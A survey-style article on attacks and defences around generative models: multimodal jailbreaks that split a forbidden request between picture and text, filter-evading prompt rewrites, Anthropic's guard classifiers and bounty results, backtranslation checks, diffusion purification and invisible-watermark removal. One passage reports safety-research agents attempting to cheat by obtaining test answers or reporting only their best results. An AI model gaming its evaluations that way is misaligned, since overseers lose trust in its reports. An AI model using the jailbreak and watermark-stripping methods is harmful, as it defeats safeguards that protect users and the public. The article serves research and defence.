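In outdoor video, detectors recognised the false sign in 83% of frames on average. The fake stop sign worked in 85% of frames in sunshine and 48% at night, and the fake speed limit sign worked in at least 97% of frames in all conditions. The researchers then drove two production cars from unnamed leading brands past printed pictures, ten times for each set-up. A false speed limit or children-crossing sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of the passes. This is stronger evidence than the eight Tesla detections, because the cars were moving and the researchers repeated each pass, but it still covers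 only what the display showed. The researchers used a driving simulator to test whether a vehicle would act on a false sign. The simulated car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten runs and did not stop for any of the older attacks.

The image generator also limits the attack. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had evidently learned too little about Chinese speed limit signs, and the attack succeeded on them only 15% of the time. When the researchers supplied a real sign as a starting point, the success rate rose to 83%.

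Ma and colleagues tested three defences that look for adversarial patches in the camera image. NutNet, which uses a generative model to spot content unlike normal pictures, was the most effective at stopping the attack, lowering its success rate to 44%. But with NutNet running, the system recognised only 4% of genuine traffic signs. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine recognition, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. With SAC, the defence from the T-shirt work, the attack succeeded 58% of the time. The researchers attribute these results to how closely the generated pictures resemble ordinary ones, which makes a filter remove both or keep both. NutNet's 44% should not count as a success, because a car that misses 96% of real signs is more dangerous than one that occasionally sees a false one.

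Checking the sign's wording is a more promising defence. In another of Ma and colleagues' tests, changing the wording reduced human recognition to 19%, but the attack still succeeded 82% of the time, the widest gap between people and detectors for any single feature. A detector that gave the word more weight would force an attacker to include it, and people would then notice the sign. Sato and colleagues tested a simple version that used text-recognition software to look for the word "stop". It caught 92% of the DeepFloyd pictures with altered wording and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones, but caught as few as 40% when the pictures differed in some other feature instead. The check would not help with signs that have no words. Defenders can also use a diffusion model to clean a suspect picture before it is classified, though this has its own weaknesses.

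### Pictures that carry part of a request

The usual attack on a multimodal assistant splits a forbidden request between an image and text. A language model picks out the part of the request that would trigger a refusal and writes a description of it, and an image generator draws the description. The attacker then sends the assistant the picture with a harmless-looking question about it. Neither input is clearly objectionable alone, and the forbidden meaning appears only when the assistant combines them.

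This may work because many open-weight assistants join an existing language model to an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into a form the language model can use. The language model may have had safety training, but the training that joins the two usually includes none. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) that a relevant picture engages this less guarded part of the system. In their first test, the open-weight assistant LLaVA-1.5 answered harmful questions much more often with a picture of the subject than with an unrelated one.

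They then built a benchmark. GPT-4 wrote questions in 13 areas that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies restrict, and the researchers discarded repetitions and any questions that GPT-4 itself answered precisely. They extracted the key phrase from each question and made three pictures from it: one drawn by Stable Diffusion, one showing the phrase as plain black text, and one combining the two. Finally, they reworded the questions to refer to the picture instead of using the key phrase. This gave them 1,680 questions and 5,040 text-image pairs, which they ran on 12 open-weight assistants with GPT-4 as the judge.

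Comparing the three kinds of picture shows what the image generator contributes. The table gives attack success rates for the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5. Its last two columns average the paper's figures over eight areas of plain harm, such as fraud and malware, and over five areas that cover politics and professional advice.

| Input | All 13 areas | Eight areas of plain harm | Five areas of politics and advice |
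|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 41% | 11% | 88% |
| Stable Diffusion picture | 45% | 16% | 92% |
| Picture of the written phrase | 72% | 55% | 98% |
| Both | 72% | 56% | 99% |

The generated picture added four points, while the written phrase added about 30. Adding the picture to the phrase made almost no difference. On the larger version of LLaVA-1.5, the picture alone added less than one point. Most of the attack's strength therefore came from the written phrase, which a few lines of ordinary software drew on a white background.

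One likely reason is that a drawing of something abstract may suggest several things, while a written phrase gives the target exactly what the question leaves out. For malware and pornography, attacks using the Stable Diffusion picture succeeded less often than those using plain text. Liu and colleagues also found that several assistants seemed safe only because they misread the picture or gave an irrelevant answer, and that none of the 12 combined a low attack success rate with a high rate of actual refusals.

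The overall 41% for text-only questions is also misleading because it includes five areas of politics and advice, where a reply can count as a successful attack for, say, giving financial information without a disclaimer. LLaVA-1.5 gave such replies nearly every time without any picture. The eight areas of plain harm are a better test of whether a picture gets the model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse.

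A simple defence, adding an instruction to refuse unsafe questions, cut the attack's success rate against LLaVA-1.5 from 77% to 16% on a smaller version of the benchmark. The instruction had less effect on other assistants, which the researchers attribute to those models being worse at following instructions.

### Pictures compared with ordinary jailbreaks

In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked whether an attacker needs the picture at all. They collected 2,000 harmful requests under 16 safety policies and built 28,000 test cases from them. In 20,000 cases, they paired a text jailbreak of the kind used on ordinary chatbots with one of four images. The other 8,000 put the harmful content in the image, using the three methods from MM-SafetyBench and a fourth, FigStep, which also presents the request as text. They used Llama Guard to evaluate the replies of ten open-weight assistants.

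| Attack | Average success over ten assistants |
|---|---|
| Text jailbreak with a blank image | 57% |
| Text jailbreak with random noise | 57% |
| Text jailbreak with an ordinary photograph | 54% |
| Text jailbreak with a relevant Stable Diffusion picture | 58% |
| Request carried by a Stable Diffusion picture | 7% |
| Request carried by a picture of the written phrase | 15% |
| Request carried by both | 19% |
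| FigStep | 12% |

These averages come from the paper's results for each model. The paper reports 50.5% for the text jailbreaks overall, but the individual results average 56.5%.

Text jailbreaks worked no better with a relevant generated image than with a blank one. Their success depended on their wording, and the assistant had inherited this weakness from its language model. When the request relied on the generated image alone, success rates ranged from 1% to 11%.

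The gap between text and picture attacks is partly a result of selection. Luo and colleagues generated 89,940 text jailbreaks, tried them on eight language models and kept the 5,000 that broke the most models. They did not filter the picture attacks this way. A fairer test would have kept only the most effective pictures as well.

The two benchmarks' results on the same target again show how much the set-up matters. Requests that used a picture of the written phrase jailbroke the smaller LLaVA-1.5 55% of the time in MM-SafetyBench's areas of plain harm but only 6.5% of the time in JailBreakV. Llama Guard could explain some of the gap, since it missed about half of the real jailbreaks in PAIR's test of judges. But that miss rate would only lower the 55% to about 29%, so the questions or the scoring rules must have mattered too. The effect of adding the drawing to the written phrase also differed,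 raising success on this model from 6.5% to 20% in JailBreakV but hardly changing it in MM-SafetyBench.

### Newer assistants

The pipeline is still in use, with newer models. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) uses MM-SafetyBench's 1,680 questions, but a Qwen model that accepts images writes the attacks, and Z-Image, a newer image generator, draws the pictures. A second, larger Qwen model acts as critic and GPT-4o as judge. The targets include Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The attacker also trains on a separate set of examples, so it is less like the fixed procedure of 2023 than like GPT-Red, another trained attacker that can use an image generator.

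*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) directly compares similar attacks in picture and text form on more recent models. It sorts the replies into refusals, misunderstandings, partial compliance and full compliance. Two of the attack types hide the request in a code or a riddle. Each figure below is a share of replies over five attempts per request.

| Target and attack | Form | Refused | Misunderstood | Fully complied |
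|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, code | Picture | 46% | 37% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, code | Text | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, riddle | Picture | 26% | 68% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, riddle | Text | 38% | 37% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, code | Picture | 20% | 13% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, code | Text | 33% | 2% | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, riddle | Picture | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, riddle | Text | 27% | 38% | 34% |

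In all four pairs, the models refused less often but misunderstood more often when given a picture instead of text. Whether pictures led to more harmful answers depended on which change was larger. With the code, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied more than three times as often when given a picture. With the riddle, both models misunderstood pictures so often that text was the more effective attack.

The same trade-off probably explains MM-SafetyBench's weak results for generated pictures. An assistant's safety training may cover pictures less thoroughly than text, but an attacker can exploit this only if the assistant understands the picture. Better vision could therefore make an assistant easier to attack with pictures unless its safety training also improves. The 2026 comparison is about delivering requests as pictures, regardless of what software made them, so it does not measure how much a better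 image generator would help an attacker.

### Attacks on the image generator itself

When an attack targets the image generator itself, the result is a harmful picture. A language model can help by rewriting a request that the generator's safeguards would otherwise block.

The 2024 survey of multimodal jailbreaks by Liu and colleagues, a different team from MM-SafetyBench's, lists several such methods. In one of them, SurrogatePrompt, a language model replaces the high-risk parts of a description with substitutes that the filter is less likely to catch. The survey expresses the general aim as an optimisation problem: find inputs x that maximise

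S_harm(M(x)), subject to S_tox(x) < ε,

where M(x) is what the target model produces, S_harm scores how harmful it is, S_tox scores how objectionable the input looks, and ε is the level at which a filter would block it. A language model suits this task because it can change how a description looks while preserving much of its meaning.

Rewriting the text of a request may no longer be enough against a well-defended system. In *Beyond Visual Safety* (2026), two text-only methods succeeded 1.8% and 3.6% of the time on GPT-5's image generation, while the paper's own method, which combines pictures with text, succeeded 98% of the time. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model, the text-only methods reached 37% and 55%, and the combined method 95%. The researchers chose which text-only methods to test, so stronger ones might have done better. The 98% measures how often GPT-5 produced a prohibited picture,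 so it cannot be compared with the rates at which assistants answered harmful questions in MM-SafetyBench or JailBreakV.

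## Language models used to build and run defences

Language models can write the many labelled examples a guard classifier needs to learn what to block. They can also check an assistant's reply before the user sees it, or produce data to retrain a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests. OpenAI changed the protected model itself by training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, whereas guard classifiers and reply checks leave the model unchanged.

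### Turning written rules into training data

Anthropic's guards are the best documented of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guards designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single approaches that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. The paper argues that a person without scientific training would need help with many steps of making a weapon, and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. An attack that works only occasionally is therefore far less useful to that person.

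Anthropic builds the guards in four steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the guards should permit and restrict. The example in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.
2. A language model writes requests that cover every category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. This is a "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse. Another model removes any refusals that appear anyway.
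3. Further software varies the examples. It translates and paraphrases them, changes the standing instructions around them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. A prompted attacker model also reads descriptions of known techniques and writes new attacks.
4. The researchers train two classifiers on the results, along with a pool of harmless conversations.

Both classifiers are themselves retrained language models. The input classifier reads the user's message. It also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the assistant, since a coded reply might get past the output classifier. The output classifier scores the reply after every token, so it can cut off a harmful answer midway. Its training minimises

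L = λL_NTP + Σₜ L_BCE(y, pₜ),

where y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if not, pₜ is the classifier's estimate of that after t tokens, and L_BCE is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the truth. L_NTP is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. Every position in the reply adds to the sum, so the classifier has to recognise a harmful reply from its opening as well as from its full text. As training goes on, pₜ gradually becomes the highest estimate so far, because in use a single score above the threshold ends the reply.

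### What the classifiers blocked, and the price

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. No participant got fully detailed answers to more than six questions, even across all their reports combined. However, the prototype was too strict to deploy because it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

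For the practical version, the researchers added many more harmless categories to the constitution, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. Anthropic then generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and ran them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to be statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computation needed by 23.7%.

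The 86% overstates the success rate of a typical attack, because the researchers had discarded prompts that failed even against a model with no safety training. In a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, 14% succeeded against safety training alone. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

Sharma and colleagues also compared their trained guard classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given only written instructions for acting as a guard. The classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. These results strongly support using a general-purpose model to make the training data and a smaller, specialised model as the guard.

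An average refusal rate can obscure how severely refusals affect a few users. The rate rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. The conflict between blocking misuse and serving legitimate users is sharper in cybersecurity, because security professionals routinely do penetration testing and red teaming, which look just like attacks. Anthropic expects Claude Fable 5 to block such requests until the company has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

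In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days. Four entrants then got past all eight questions, and one of them, a team of two, did so with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, both advantages that a real attacker would lack. An automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute later reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* also defeated the original system.

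### The successor of January 2026

The first system had a serious weakness because it read requests and replies separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could break up a request or disguise an answer so that neither looked harmful by itself, but the disguises made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. The size of the loss varied widely, so a better disguise might reduce the model's capability less.

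The researchers replaced the input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply alongside the request. It more than halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, but it needed 50% more computation. To bring the cost down, they added a linear probe, a short calculation on the numbers inside the guarded model as it writes:

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b).

Here ψ is the list of internal values at the current token, W and b are constants learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability of harm. The guarded model computes ψ anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open-weight model, the researchers estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

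In the final system, the probe screens every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Blocking then depends on a weighted average of the two scores. The table compares the four designs. A vulnerability counts as serious if it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computation, relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Refusals of real traffic |
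|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving in computation compared with their own exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. The saving is about 29-fold compared with the previous generation. A more useful figure is the final system's overhead, which Anthropic estimates at about 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

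The refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the 0.38 points reported in 2025, but most of that improvement came before the probe. The table's version of the previous generation already had a rate of 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

Testers spent 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the previous generation's rate, the same number of attempts would have found about four serious vulnerabilities, with roughly a 12% chance of finding at most one. The result is encouraging but rests on very few events. A bounty programme can also miss vulnerabilities. Using automated tools and substantial effort, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers in sequence, which no participant fully broke.

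### Checking a reply by guessing the request

Training a guard takes data and computing power that many developers lack. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, propose a check that needs no training at all. An attacker controls the wording of a request but has much less control over the wording of the reply, so the defence works from the reply:

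1. The target model answers the user's message. If it refuses, the user gets a standard refusal.
2. If it complies, a second model reads only the reply and guesses what request would have produced it. When several are possible, it gives the most harmful.
3. The target model receives the guessed request, which states the purpose plainly because no attacker has disguised it.
4. If the target refuses the guessed request, the user gets the standard refusal. Otherwise the user gets the original reply, unchanged.

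Davis and colleagues' judge reconstructs requests in the same way, but it does so to count successful attacks after the event.

A bad guess could make the system refuse a harmless question. To prevent this, the researchers measure how well the guessed request s′ explains the reply. They take the average

ℓ = (1/N) Σᵢ log P(oᵢ | s′, o₁…oᵢ₋₁),

where oᵢ is the i-th token of the reply and P is the probability the target model gives it after reading s′ and the earlier tokens. If ℓ falls below a threshold, the guess does not fit and the user gets the original reply. The filter needs the target's token probabilities, so the researchers could use it only on open-weight models, although a provider could apply it to its own.

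The table gives PAIR's success rate on 50 harmful requests. For the third column, PAIR developed its messages against the model alone. For the last column, it could search against the model and the defence together.

| Target | No defence | Backtranslation, attacker unaware | Backtranslation, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 12% | 24% |
| Llama 2 | 36% | 2% | 6% |
| Vicuna | 92% | 6% | 44% |

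The last column is the fairer test, since attackers can usually query the defended product. Backtranslation still did much better there than the other defences. When the attacker could adapt, paraphrasing the user's message before answering it left PAIR's success rate against Vicuna at 96%. But the scoring favoured every defence, because the researchers counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 rated the reply 10 out of 10 for harm.

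The method's main limitation, as Vicuna's 44% suggests, is that the target has to refuse the plain version of a harmful request. Vicuna had little safety training, and on a model with none, the check would do almost nothing. Wang and colleagues also expect the method to work poorly on replies in cipher, because the second model may not be able to work out the request. They did not test attacks that use a model's internal calculations to search for ways past the whole defended system.

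The check roughly doubled the time needed to answer ordinary questions, from 42 to 87 seconds on the researchers' hardware. Most of the extra time was spent generating a second answer that users never see. The first few words of that answer usually show whether it is a refusal, so stopping it after 20 tokens cut the average to 50 seconds and let only slightly more attacks through. Users still have to wait for the complete reply before they see any of it, whereas Anthropic's output classifier can work while the text appears. The quality of ordinary answers fell slightly, from 8.71 to 8.60 out of 10 for GPT-3.5 and from 6.80 to 6.34 for Vicuna.

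In a newer check, the model that held the conversation also assesses it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, and Claude then classifies whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should look at it. The conversation is already in the computer's memory, so the assessment requires only a few extra tokens. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

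That error rate would be too high for blocking conversations automatically. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, a check with these rates would raise about 13 false alarms for every real case. Anthropic uses the assessments as a preliminary step, alongside its other classifiers and human review. Since June 2026, the assessments have revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

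### Retraining a model that has lost its refusals

Some people publish modified versions of open-weight models that no longer refuse requests. In an experiment that Skye and Eam published in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol tried to restore refusals in such a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B. Working as an agent for 12 hours with one graphics card, it repeatedly wrote example conversations, trained Gemma on them and measured the result. Each attempt started from the same modified model, so only the lessons from earlier attempts carried over.

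The version the agent selected was trained on only 1,098 different conversations. In some, the assistant refuses a dishonest request and then helps with an honest alternative, which teaches the model more than refusing alone would. The researchers tested the model on 337 questions that the agent had not used during development. GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, graded each answer three times.

| Version of Gemma 4 12B | Harmful help given | Harmless requests refused |
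|---|---|---|
| Google's official release | 26 of 663 judgments | 8 of 348 judgments |
| Modified, without refusals | 470 of 663 | 0 of 348 |
| Retrained by GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 663 | 25 of 348 |

The retrained model gave less harmful help than Google's own release, but it refused harmless requests about three times as often. Much of its safety may therefore come from refusing more requests of every kind. The test questions came from the same two public collections as the development questions, so the results show that the repair carried over to new questions similar to those used in development. The results include no jailbreak attempts.

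The researchers left biological and medical questions out of both sets to avoid triggering safeguards. The agent therefore could not measure its progress in biology, one of the fields where Anthropic's classifiers are meant to prevent the worst harm, and the near-perfect score does not cover biology.

Anthropic has tried repair on a larger scale, using Claude to work on ten kinds of failure one at a time, including deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks. For each, Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the starting model and a perfect score, depending on the failure. The best ones also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours with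 just over 2,000 training examples, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

Agents that do this work also need supervision. In 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, a monitoring model found attempts to cheat, such as obtaining the test answers or reporting only the best results.

### Whether a defence inherits the model's blind spots

A defence built with a language model could miss whatever that model refuses to handle. This caused the gap in the Gemma experiment. Anthropic avoids the problem in its training data by using a helpful-only model, which outsiders who rent a hosted model can seldom do. But during the public challenge, the Claude model that graded answers refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader properly would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of all submissions.

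If the model that writes the training examples fails to produce a certain attack, the gap is harder to notice than a refusal, because a test written by a similar model will probably omit that attack too. The evidence from Constitutional Classifiers is mixed. The classifiers blocked over 95% of jailbreaks that used techniques kept out of the training examples, so they had learned more than a list of known techniques. But in that automated evaluation, no single way of disguising the questions got answers to all ten, whereas people in the public challenge found a universal jailbreak within a week.

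The weakness that the exchange classifier addressed seems to have come from the earlier classifier's limited access to the conversation rather than from poor training examples. Cunningham and colleagues gave an ordinary input classifier access to the replies too, without training it in any new way, and serious vulnerabilities became less than half as frequent. Only two were found in the new system, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

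A guard may also share the weaknesses of the model it protects. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models and uses them to protect other Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues measured how closely different guards' scores agreed on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. The scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. This is a little surprising because the probe reads the internal values of the model under attack. The benefit seems to come from using guards that rely on different kinds of information. However, all the guards came from Anthropic and were trained on similar data. The study did not include a guard built from another company's model, which would be the most direct test of inherited weaknesses.

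*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes a lack of "metacognitive coherence" in leading models, which may answer a request that they would label harmful if asked to classify it. Backtranslation and self-assessment exploit this inconsistency by asking the model again in a plainer form. They cannot help when the model fails to detect the harm in either form.

Such failures are also hard to measure with other models. The 78% for self-assessment is a share of the conversations that another classifier flagged, so conversations that both missed don't lower it. In the Gemma experiment, one OpenAI model wrote the examples and another graded the answers, so a misjudgement common to both would have raised the score. People outside the company can find some of the failures that these measurements miss. Government testers from the United States and Britain examined several versions of the classifiers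 for Anthropic and found a range of vulnerabilities, some after the system was in use.

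## Diffusion models that clean images, and the same operation used to strip protection

Because a diffusion model draws pictures by removing noise, it can also clean existing pictures. A program adds noise to a photograph and the model then removes it, which mostly preserves large shapes but erases most faint patterns. If an attacker added a faint pattern to fool a classifier, removing it is a defence, known as diffusion purification. The same operation strips away protection if an artist added the pattern to stop people copying a style, or an AI company added it to mark the picture as generated.

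### What the noise removes

Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, give a formula for adding all the noise at once:

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here x is the original picture as a list of pixel values, x_t is the noisy version after t steps, and ε is random noise, drawn from a bell curve separately for each pixel value. The number a_t lies between 0 and 1 and falls as t grows. The picture is unchanged when a_t is 1 and almost pure noise when a_t is near 0. The model then removes the noise step by step, as it does when it generates a new picture.

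Choosing a_t involves a trade-off. As a made-up example, suppose brightness runs from −1 to 1. The outline of a cat differs from its background by 1.0, its whiskers differ from its fur by 0.2, and an attacker has shifted some pixels by 0.06, or 3% of the full range. The table shows what remains of each difference, divided by the typical size of the noise.

| a_t | Outline | Whiskers | Planted change |
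|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

With little noise, the whiskers are still clear, but some of the planted change also remains. At 0.90, the planted change is far weaker than the noise, and the whiskers are hard to make out. At 0.50, even the outline is only as strong as the noise, so the model may draw a different animal.

These ratios are for single pixels. Noise averages out over larger areas, so across 100 pixels each ratio is ten times higher, which is why an outline can survive heavy noise. The planted change also covers many pixels, and at 0.90 its ratio over 100 of them would be 1.8. A program given the pattern could still detect it, but the diffusion model works without it and fills in what ordinary pictures usually contain.

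### DiffPure and the attacks that adapted to it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this operation into a defence called DiffPure, which cleans each picture before an ordinary classifier sees it. They proved that clean and attacked pictures become statistically more alike as the noise increases. They also proved a limit on how far the cleaned picture x̂ can end up from the original x. In the notation above, with high probability,

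‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁√((1 − a_t)/a_t) + ½C₂ ln(1/a_t),

where δ is the planted change and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on the amount of noise. Both added terms grow with the noise, which is the cost of cleaning. The limit is never smaller than the planted change itself, so it does not guarantee that cleaning brings the picture any closer to the original.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and let the attacker shift each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. DiffPure's robust accuracy, the share of pictures classified correctly under attack, was 70.64%. The best comparable classifier trained on attacked pictures, a method called adversarial training, scored 65.24%. On ImageNet, which has larger pictures and many more classes, DiffPure scored between 41% and 44% against attacks half as strong.

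DiffPure's advantage was greater on unfamiliar attacks. A classifier trained against one kind of pixel change scored 49% on that kind but 4.8% on an attack that bends the picture slightly. DiffPure, which was not trained on either attack, scored 70% and 55%. But it was slow and could not correct changes to colour.

An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can look for a change that survives it. This requires working out how each pixel affects the classifier's answer after many rounds of denoising. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the difficulty to the memory the calculation needs, signals that can shrink to nothing or grow out of control, and noise that differs on every run. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the mathematical shortcut Nie and colleagues had used to save memory produced weak attacks. They approximated the cleaning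 with fewer steps, which let them calculate the effect of each pixel directly, and averaged over repeated runs. With the same type of attack, DiffPure scored 74.38% under the old calculation and 46.84% under theirs. A similar defence fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% for DiffPure with another adapted attack, so the lower figure does not depend on one team's method.

Much of the remaining robustness comes from randomness. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, removing the randomness from the denoising step cut robust accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the exact random noise that the defence would use. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, cite the resulting robust accuracy as 16.8%, which is closer to a measure of the cleaning alone.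 A real attacker would not normally know the noise in advance, so the figures around 46% are a better guide to how the defence would perform.

Liu and Wei also found that purification moves a picture further from the original rather than restoring it. In one CIFAR-10 test, the average distance rose from 1.08 before cleaning to 3.64 afterwards. When they held the random noise fixed, however, cleaning shrank a cluster of slightly different versions of one picture to about a quarter of its original radius, which reduces the differences an attacker can make. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise found that purifiers mostly smooth planted changes and seldom reverse them.

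### Generated pictures for adversarial training

A diffusion model can also help before the classifier is in use, by supplying extra pictures for adversarial training. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) took an existing training method and replaced its generated pictures with ones from a newer diffusion model. They added up to 50 million generated pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. Their best classifier reached 70.69% robust accuracy, 4.58 points above the previous record for classifiers trained without outside data, and correctly classified 93.25% of unattacked pictures. People could not tell the two generators' pictures apart, so the gain came from differences too subtle to see and from changes to the scale of training.

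The score is almost the same as DiffPure's original 70.64%, but it is more trustworthy because the classifier has no random cleaning step to interfere with an attack, and the standard test that Wang, Pang and colleagues used is reliable for classifiers of this kind. The extra computation also happens during training, so each new picture takes no longer to classify. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains from training the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representation of pictures. Purification still has the advantage of working with an existing classifier and not requiring the type of attack to be known beforehand.

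### Purification in 2026

Newer purifiers adjust a picture repeatedly instead of cleaning it in one pass. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) compares a diffusion model's predictions at several noise levels. Heavy noise gives a smooth overall structure with little of the attack left, and light noise restores detail. On CIFAR-10, TARO achieved 88.57% robust accuracy, compared with 51.25% for DiffPure.

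They also used DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth changes resembling natural variation in a picture. A version of DiffPure scored 0% against it. TARO scored 90.10% when combined with a learned model of what attacks look like, but this test used only 64 pictures in each of three trials. In a stricter test that followed the whole cleaning process, the combined version scored 87.50%. A plain version scored 71.09%, down from 88.27% in the main test, which took a shortcut through the process. The researchers ran all these attacks on their own defence. TARO also needs testing by other teams, because DiffPure lost more than 20 points when outsiders tested it.

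Researchers are also moving from cleaning tiny pictures to cleaning the screens that AI agents read. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave an agent simulated shop pages with five products each. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product so that the agent would choose it. The change was visible but left the product recognisable. On 60 pages, a diffusion purifier kept the agent's accuracy at 85%. Simple measures such as image compression that did no more harm than the purifier on ordinary pages kept it at 40% at most.

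Shrinking photographs to the diffusion model's usual size before cleaning them lowered the agent's score on questions about text in the photographs by 35.7 percentage points, because small letters disappeared. Cleaning the photographs in overlapping tiles at full size lowered it by 4.0 points. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) proposes choosing the amount of noise separately for each picture, but on the shop pages, estimating the amount this way made the agent no more robust than using a fixed amount. The 85% figure assumes that the attacker knows which model the agent uses but doesn't know that a purifier protects it.

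### Removing invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is a hidden message in the pixels that software can read, for example to identify a picture as AI-generated. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, studied an attacker who has the marked picture but neither the secret key nor access to the detector. They proved that adding noise and regenerating the picture limits every possible detector, including ones that nobody has invented yet. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of unmarked pictures, the share of marked pictures it misses is at least

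Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − f) − d).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and d is the size of the watermark's change across the whole picture divided by the amount of noise, both measured in the representation the model uses. At a 1% false alarm rate, a watermark with d = 1 escapes detection at least 91% of the time, and one with d = 3 at least 25% of the time. A stronger watermark is harder to remove but changes the picture more.

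Zhao and colleagues tested four kinds of watermark on 500 photographs and 500 generated pictures. For three of them, regeneration removed at least 98% of the marks. The fourth, StegaStamp, resisted all but heavy noise, which lowered the quality of the result, but StegaStamp itself had visibly blurred the pictures. Zhao and colleagues also proved that a model that can restore a noisy unmarked picture can restore the marked version almost as reliably, so better image generators should make removal less damaging.

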